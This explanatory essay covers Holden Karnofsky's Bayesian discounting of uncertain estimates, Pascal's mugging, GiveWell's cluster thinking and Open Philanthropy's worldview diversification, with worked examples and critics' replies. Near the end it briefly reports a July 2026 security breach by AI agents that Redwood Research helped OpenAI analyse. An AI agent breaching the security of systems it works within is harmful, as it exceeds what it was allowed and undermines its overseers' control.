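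This is the 2011 formula with the prior as one model among several. Suppose Karnofsky's poor record as an investor suggests that he loses $20 on a typical bet, with a *u* of $10. Suppose also that the coin calculation has a *u* of $1 and the business calculation has a *u* of $50. The combined value is then about $49 for the coin bet and about −$17 for the business bet, so he should take the coin bet and refuse the business bet.

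Karnofsky then considers a claim that a donation will save 10^50 lives. Someone with no idea how likely this is may choose a probability of 10^-6, because anything lower feels overconfident. The expected value is then 10^44 lives, and the person has gone from confusion to certainty that the donation is overwhelmingly valuable. In Karnofsky's framework, 10^44 is the result of one very uncertain model. He supposes that better versions could give anything from about 0 to 10^49, with similar probability for each power of ten. An estimate this uncertain provides almost no information, so the combined result stays close to what one expects from donations in general.

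Suppose donations of this size typically save one life, give or take a factor of ten, and the figure of 10^44 is uncertain by 50 powers of ten. Applying the formula to the exponents gives 0.018, so the adjusted estimate is 10^0.018, or about 1.04 lives. If the figure is uncertain by only five powers of ten, the adjusted estimate is about 49 lives. As in 2011, the uncertainty has to grow with the claim, or a large enough claim will still produce a large adjusted estimate.

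Karnofsky said that his prior describes expected values, not actual outcomes. Several of a naive investor's 100 investments might bring enormous gains, even though each was a bad bet when he made it. Similarly, some donations may turn out extraordinarily well, although hardly any has an extraordinary expected value beforehand.

### Bounded utility and extinction risk

Karnofsky thought a bounded utility function might be appropriate but did not fully explain what is wrong with Pascal's mugging. He wanted to be someone who would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse to give $1 to a stranger who merely claims he will save N lives with it.

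A ceiling on value does not produce this pattern. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than a trillion lives, and N is 10^50. The reliable offer saves ten lives on average, but the ceiling reduces its expected value to 10^-37 of a life, so he would have to refuse it as well. In his framework, the offers differ because a better model would hardly change the estimate for the reliable one but might change the estimate for the stranger's almost without limit. He was therefore objecting to unreliable numbers rather than to small probabilities as such.

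For the same reason, Karnofsky denied that his argument rules out work to prevent human extinction. He had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause. He wrote that he believed in the rule of taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, even without precise estimates, and that donors can become less uncertain by getting to know the people and the issues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from artificial intelligence, asked him to add that it considered the risk it works on highly probable.

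### Problems with the model

In the main illustration in Karnofsky's *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, Alice considers putting $1,000 into a friend's plan for a smartphone operating system. She roughly calculates that the investment will be worth $20,000 in five years, but the right figure could easily be $20 or $20 million. An estimate based on similar investors' records is $1,454, and one based on two friends' opinions is $500. Combining the three estimates gives $960, so she would lose money. If her own model becomes far more optimistic and more uncertain, the combined figure falls slightly, to $896. If her model becomes more robust, the combined figure rises to $6,569.

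The combined figures are all medians, so the result is equally likely to fall above or below each one. Expected value is a mean, and when Cotton-Barratt asked for the means, the first combined estimate had a mean of $5,289, which implies that Alice should invest. Karnofsky explained that he had chosen very fat-tailed distributions so that nobody could accuse him of relying on thin tails, and that these make the means unrealistically high. He added a disclaimer to the paper.

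| Alice's own model | Combined median | Combined mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $960 | $5,289 |
| Wildly optimistic and uncertain | $896 | $5,310 |
| More robust | $6,569 | $11,674 |

The wilder model barely changes the mean, so Karnofsky's point about robustness holds in this example. Cotton-Barratt thought that the wilder model more than doubled the mean, but he seems to have read the figure for the robust model. However, Karnofsky's example does not show that someone who maximises expected value should turn the investment down.

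The result also depends on how one counts perspectives. If one model gives 0 and another gives 90, and both are equally uncertain, the combined value is 45. Adding a slight variant of the first model lowers it to 30, although, as Cotton-Barratt objected, the variant adds hardly any new information. Colin Rust, another commenter, gave a formula that corrects for correlation between models, which brings the value back to about 45, but using it requires knowing the correlations. In the vaccine example, experts may prefer the vaccine charity because similar charities have a good track record, in which case expert opinion and track record are partly the same evidence.

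Beckstead questioned the weighting. Suppose one model gives 1,000 with a *u* of 10 and another gives 10,000 with a *u* of 100. The formula gives 1,089, even though a value that low is almost impossible under the second model. He would have expected Karnofsky to weight each model's result by the probability that the model is correct, which gives 5,500 if both are equally likely to be correct. Karnofsky agreed that this is right when only one of the models can be true, but said that his were overlapping ways of looking at the same question. Cotton-Barratt thought neither assumption could be exactly right, and that when two models with so little uncertainty give such different results, one of them is probably badly wrong.

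The rule for combining models matters a great deal in Pascal's mugging. Under Beckstead's method, a one-in-a-million chance that the model that estimates 10^44 lives is correct still adds 10^38 lives to the expected value, while Karnofsky's formula makes the same model almost irrelevant. His limit on uncertain arguments therefore comes from his rule for combining models, which someone can reject while accepting that all models are fallible.

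A limit can also hide real differences in scale. Wiblin imagined that we believed the solar system was all there is, gave the space charity full marks for importance, and still preferred another charity. If astronomers then discovered that the universe was 10^22 times larger, our preference would not change, because the space charity already had full marks. Karnofsky did not think this was necessarily wrong. That seems right if we have no idea whether the charity makes colonisation more or less likely, because a larger universe then raises the stakes in both directions. But if we have good reason to think the charity helps even slightly, ignoring the discovery is a mistake.

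Beckstead similarly objected that a speculative worry about causing a nuclear meltdown should outweigh several certain but trivial reasons for an action. Karnofsky answered that uncertainty only sets an upper limit on an argument's weight, so a moderately certain argument can matter a lot if the stakes are high. This deals with many of the awkward cases, but someone still has to judge where to set the limit.

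### GiveWell's later practice

In December 2023 GiveWell explained how it planned to handle uncertainty and endorsed "cluster-style thinking". It was responding partly to Noah Haber, who had proposed running simulations and judging programmes by a pessimistic result, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that most of its inputs were already sceptical, so this would penalise uncertain programmes twice. Simulations also can't account for benefits missing from the model.

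GiveWell preferred to ask other questions alongside the calculation, such as whether experts it trusted were excited about a programme and whether the charity had a good track record. It did not always convert the answers into the same units. It had consulted decision-makers at four organisations in finance and philanthropy, and none would rely entirely on a quantitative model. Their views are evidence of how experienced people make decisions, but don't show whether that approach works. GiveWell still called its cost-effectiveness estimates its most important perspective, and admitted it had no settled way to weigh the others consistently.

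When Adam Salisbury, who wrote the statement, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether GiveWell's methods could withstand Pascal's mugging. If GiveWell multiplies a trial's result by a fixed percentage, as in its deworming discount, a larger, less believable result still produces a higher estimate. Another reader suggested cluster thinking as the answer, but the first doubted it would help unless the estimates changed. That worry is reasonable when the estimate gets more weight than any other perspective.

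Recent reviews of past grants have given GiveWell more reason for caution. In a June 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*, GiveWell staff said that a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian caregivers small sums to have children vaccinated, had prevented about 8,000 deaths instead of the predicted 4,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as expected. GiveWell's original estimate of the grant's cost-effectiveness had been close to the minimum for funding. In another programme that installs chlorine dispensers at water sources, only about a third as many people as expected were treating their water. Cohen concluded that the estimates are "pretty noisy" and that GiveWell should look for information outside its models.

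Salisbury drew a similar lesson from a grant to improve the supply of the antibiotic amoxicillin in Tanzania. The organisation GiveWell funded also helped the government forecast its need for bed nets and HIV drugs, which nobody had predicted. He began to put more weight on signs such as a good relationship between an organisation and the government, and less on a detailed chain of expected steps.

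Julie Faller, who manages several of GiveWell's grantmaking teams, described a less radical use of such information. Staff may respond to a strong track record by raising a programme's probability of success in the model. GiveWell also recently turned down a vaccination programme after good data on vaccine coverage convinced staff that the modelled disease figures were too high. In Karnofsky's terms, such adjustments are still sequence thinking, because they don't limit how much the final estimate can count.

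## Why does Open Philanthropy divide its money between worldviews?

GiveWell's discounts and second opinions help it choose between programmes that all aim to improve people's lives. Open Philanthropy also pays for work to protect farm animals and prevent global catastrophes, and reasonable people disagree about how much, if at all, some of this work matters. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky used the example of hens to show how much can depend on such a disagreement.

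Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns for cage-free eggs spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 200 × 2 × 0.25 = 100 hen-years, at one cent each. GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. A donor who values a hen's year as much as a person's should think the campaigns about 10,000 times as cost-effective. One who values people 100 times as much should still think them about 100 times as cost-effective, and one who gives hens no weight should think they achieve nothing. The two causes are equally cost-effective only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the right ratio would be near that.

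He mentioned that a Bayesian adjustment should narrow the gap, but he did not know by how much and did not apply one. Even if an adjustment corrected the rough count of hens spared, a funder would still have to decide how much a hen's life is worth.

Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. These beliefs may concern morality, facts or methods, including how to handle uncertainty. Open Philanthropy practised worldview diversification, which meant putting substantial, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible.

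### The expected value argument

Karnofsky took seriously the case for backing a single worldview. Investors diversify partly to avoid losing everything, but a foundation does not go bankrupt when its grants fail, and Open Philanthropy aimed to be neutral about risk. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the others, giving it all the money looks like the best choice even if it has only a 1% chance of being right.

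Holden Karnofsky's answer starts from diminishing returns. He thought tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a cause like farm animal welfare, and guessed that ten times as much would do only about twice as much good. The footnotes to *Worldview Diversification* apply this to an example with ten worldviews. At a given level of funding, the best one does 5 units of good and each of the other nine does 1, so funding all ten at that level does 5 + 9 = 14 units. If the best one got all the money instead, it would have ten times the funding but do only twice as much good, or 10 units.

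The result depends on how much better the best worldview is. If it is *k* times as good as each of the others, spreading the money evenly does *k* + 9 units of good and concentrating it does 2*k*, so spreading does more good only if *k* is less than nine. A donor can do better than either by dividing the money unevenly, giving more to the best worldview until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere. The last column below shows the best worldview's share under that rule, assuming that every tenfold increase in spending doubles the good.

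| Advantage of the best worldview | Good done if spread evenly | Good done if concentrated | Best worldview's ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 14 | 10 | 53% |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 | 72% |
| 100 times | 109 | 200 | 99% |
| 10,000 times | 10,009 | 20,000 | over 99.9% |

If one worldview has an advantage of five, the other nine already get almost half the money under ordinary expected value reasoning. They get practically nothing when the advantage is 10,000, as in the hen example. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* explains that without diminishing returns, a Bayesian would fund only the cause with the highest expected value.

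Karnofsky recognised that his argument works only if the worldviews have reasonably similar expected value. He thought they were "in the same ballpark", a judgement he found hard to model and linked to cluster thinking. He knew people who would focus on the far future even if there were a 99% chance that the arguments for doing so were wrong. He was less sure of any worldview than they were, partly because intelligent people who knew the arguments for each one still rejected it.

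Another example in the footnotes seems to make a stronger case for spreading the money, but it assumes that the worldviews have nearly equal expected value, which a critic would dispute. In the example, one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading the money does at least 1,008 units of good, while concentrating it does about 208. But each worldview is equally likely to be the one worth 1,000, so the apparent best is worth 104 in expectation and each of the others about 101.

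### Agreements between people with different values

A second argument doesn't require comparing how much good each worldview does. Loosely following John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", it imagines people with different worldviews agreeing on rules before they know which of them will be rich. Suppose there are ten such people, each equally likely to end up with all the money, and returns diminish as before. If the rich person spends everything on one cause, that cause gets 2 units of good and the others get nothing, so each person can expect 0.2. If they agree to share, every cause gets 1 unit for certain. The rich person then gets 1 unit instead of 2, but everyone has reason to accept the deal in advance.

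This argument is persuasive if worldviews resemble people whose values no argument could reconcile. It is weaker where worldviews differ about facts, because then some of them are mistaken, and fairness does not require anyone to fund those. It also matters who takes part in the agreement. Karnofsky spoke of people, and noted only that he could imagine extending the idea to animals.

Karnofsky also had practical reasons. Staff who know several causes can quickly expand work on whichever one later looks best, and can advise donors with different priorities. Working on several causes also makes it easier to learn from failure. A foundation that makes long-shot bets in a single cause may never succeed, and then it cannot tell bad luck from bad judgement. If it backs ten independent causes, each with a 10% chance of a great success, it has a 65% chance of at least one. He thought diversification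 made sense for large funders, but not for someone giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

### Separate buckets of money

In a 2018 update on how it chose causes, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants, instead of continuing to hold all grants to a single benchmark. It would judge grants in a long-termist bucket by how much they improved civilisation's long-run prospects, and grants in near-termist buckets by their results within about 50 years. In one near-termist bucket it would count only effects on humans, and in another it would also count effects on animals.

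Open Philanthropy could instead have assigned each worldview a probability and compared everything on one scale. Karnofsky, who wrote the update, pointed out that the answer can then depend on the choice of unit. Suppose we think it equally likely that a human is worth 100 chickens or a million. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.01 or 0.000001, about 0.005 on average, so one human is worth about 200 chickens. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 or 1,000,000, about 500,000 on average. If helping one human costs as much as helping 10,000 chickens, helping chickens is 50 times better by the first calculation and helping humans is 50 times better by the second, even though the beliefs are the same. Karnofsky found human units more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing them.

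He also thought a single calculation would treat some worldviews unfairly. Some people may give weight only to humans because they distrust numerical guesses about how much animals matter. Assigning their view a guessed probability and accepting whatever follows assumes that the method they object to is sound.

Another reason was what Karnofsky called the "outlier opportunities" principle. A funder might have $100 million to divide between cage-free campaigns and GiveWell's top charities. Each dollar given to the campaigns improves 1,000 years of chicken life, worth 5 human years if a chicken counts 0.5% as much as a person. The charities improve one human year for every $500, so the campaigns are 2,500 times as good. Then someone finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. This is 1,000 times better than the usual charities but still less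 than half as good as the campaigns. Karnofsky would fund it anyway, because it is an extraordinary opportunity for helping people, and the campaigns would lose only an ordinary amount of good by their own standard. If the 0.5% is right, this gives up 5 million human years of improvement to gain 2 million, so the principle appeals only to someone who already doubts that figure.

Karnofsky saw more than a 10% chance that, because of the long-term future, he would eventually value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as highly as he would by counting lives saved today. If he compared all causes on a single scale, that possibility alone would make preventing extinction 100 billion times as valuable and leave almost nothing for other causes. Instead, he expected to recommend giving at least 50% of the available money to long-termist work and about 10% to "straightforward charity",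 which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations.

Karnofsky admitted he could not fully explain the 10%. It seemed clear to him that less than 1% was too little, and that more than 50% was too much if other work could do far more good. Some of his colleagues worried that without such giving they might deceive themselves about their more ambitious projects.

Karnofsky wanted the shares of money to reflect how plausible each worldview was and how much would be at stake if it were true. Weighing the stakes requires comparing the worldviews with each other, which separate buckets were a way to avoid. He said the result would probably be a compromise, and gave no formula for how much the stakes should count.

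### Coefficient Giving's policy

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current policy page, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Its main argument is now incommensurability, the idea that different values may share no common scale. For example, some people may think that treating human and animal suffering as equal misses what is distinctively bad about human suffering. Coefficient Giving therefore generally divides money based on how credible it finds each worldview. It calls this stance controversial and accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

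This argument works without assuming that one worldview is less than nine times as good as another, because no such ratio exists without a common scale. But without that scale, Coefficient Giving also cannot claim that its division of money does more good overall than a different one, which is a large concession for a foundation that aims to help others as much as it can.

Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, had historically tried to make the last dollar do equal good within causes, and sometimes across them. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger wrote that, with nearly every fund's budget growing in 2026, he wanted staff to think less about such trade-offs and more about ambitious goals, such as founding organisations that did not yet exist. He acknowledged that hard choices between worldviews remained.

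In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) confirms the figure. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge, mainly because the foundation expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years. Part of the money has gone into Coefficient Giving's largest grant so far, $276 million for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to which GiveWell contributed $64 million.

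Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the foundation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. GiveWell's recommendations could therefore receive about half of that year's total. This is consistent with the 2018 plan, which set 10% as a minimum share of all the money over time.

Diversification was a minor reason for the increase. Coefficient Giving's minimum standard for global health grants had fallen to roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's was 6, so the same money would do more good if moved to GiveWell. Berger also saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest form of worldview diversification, but a colleague thought the comparison of standards already covered this.

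### Long shots

Each worldview's share can still go to projects that will probably fail. In a 2016 post on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. One of its models was the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution and is widely credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. A single success on that scale could make up for many failures, although we can't infer from famous successes how many failures there were.

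In the post, Open Philanthropy also rejects some of the safeguards of cluster thinking. It would not require strong evidence or defer to expert opinion, because ideas backed by both usually have funders already. It relied on staff who knew a field deeply, and asked how much good a project could do at best and how much harm at worst. Karnofsky had made an exception in 2014 for promising but probably flawed ideas, and this approach turned that exception into a normal way of making grants.

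Coefficient Giving has since become a little more cautious. In *Hits-Based Giving*, it still aims for the highest expected value, but notes that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that failed bets can have real costs. It treats these as practical reasons to prefer safer options. Karnofsky went further in 2011, when he argued for discounting rough estimates even if they were unbiased.

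The 2016 post on worldviews gave work on risks from artificial intelligence as an example of a cause that would more likely than not have no impact. Berger told Smith that the early thinking was "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety research in 2025, worth $157 million in total, compared with $46 million the year before. Berger wrote in his letter that more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more practical, so money and talent had become the main constraints.

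Berger thinks the early grants look good in hindsight. One grantee, Redwood Research, helped OpenAI analyse a security breach by AI agents in July 2026. This is good evidence that the foundation noticed an important problem early and that some of its grantees are useful, but weaker evidence that the grants have served their main purpose of making a catastrophe less likely.

### Gains from trade

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023), the researcher Nuño Sempere argued that giving each cause a fixed amount every year wastes money by every worldview's own standard. Suppose an extra million dollars would do 10 units of good for health or 2 for animals in the first year, and 4 for health or 6 for animals in the second. Moving a million from animals to health in the first year, and a million back in the second, gains health 10 − 4 = 6 units and animals 6 − 2 = 4.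 Both causes do better, and nobody has to decide how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other.

This objection is sound against fixed yearly budgets, but weaker if each bucket has a share of the total capital and can choose when to spend it. Health could then spend a million early while animal welfare saved a million for later. This would bring the same gains without a trade. The 2018 update let each bucket either make grants or save its money. But it also favoured stable yearly budgets, which help staff to plan, and such budgets bring back some of the waste.

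Saving does not help when the whole outlook for a cause changes, and for such cases Karnofsky suggested deals between worldviews. For example, the long-termist bucket might get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within 100 years turned out to be above some level, and less if it was low. One bucket could also lend to another. If the next decade is crucial for AI, the global health bucket could give up money now in return for more later. Repayment would be hard to guarantee, because by then a new threat to humanity might seem more important than keeping the promise. A single foundation can enforce such deals more easily than separate donors can, but its leaders have to decide what supporters of each worldview would have agreed to.

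Sempere regarded trading as a stopgap because the terms would depend on who bargained best. He suspected that funders would do better to ask how much they value each kind of result. He thought better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions, though he conceded that methods for comparing speculative long-term projects were still very rudimentary. If Coefficient Giving is right that some values can't be measured on a common scale, research cannot discover a correct exchange rate between them. The foundation could still choose a rate and apply it consistently, which is enough to avoid the waste.

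### Should animals get more?

Other critics thought more of the near-term money should go to animals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the research group Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study how much animals' welfare matters compared with people's. By 2023 critics were using the results to argue that cage-free campaigns did about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Only 17% of Open Philanthropy's near-term money had gone to animals in an average year, and the critics wanted that share to approach a majority over several years. By their estimate, the campaigns would still do about ten times as much good per dollar as the charities if pleasure and pain were only 1% of what matters, or if a person's welfare counted 100 times as much as an equal amount of an animal's.

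Open Philanthropy replied that it estimated the gap at no more than tenfold, which was well within the margin of error. It had not decided whether to equalise returns between work for humans and work for animals. It kept its figures private, so outsiders could not check them.

Another reply pointed out that Rethink Priorities had measured animals' welfare against a fixed human value, which tends to favour animals, just as measuring in human lives favoured chickens in the example above. This makes the factor of 1,000 less reliable, but it does not show that humans should come first. A larger brain might make pain more intense, or it might give an animal other ways to learn, so that it needs intense pain less.

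Coefficient Giving already compares goods that its own policy page treats as hard to weigh, such as income and length of life. Under its current standard for global health, a grant should either save a year of healthy life for every $100 or, for each dollar spent, do as much good as giving $1,000 to people who earn $50,000 a year. That makes a year of healthy life worth $100,000 of extra income for such people. If the foundation can choose a working exchange rate between health and income, the lack of a common scale for humans and animals is not enough reason to avoid choosing one for hens. The most plausible reason is the size of the disagreement, since few people think health or income is worthless, but many think a hen's welfare is.
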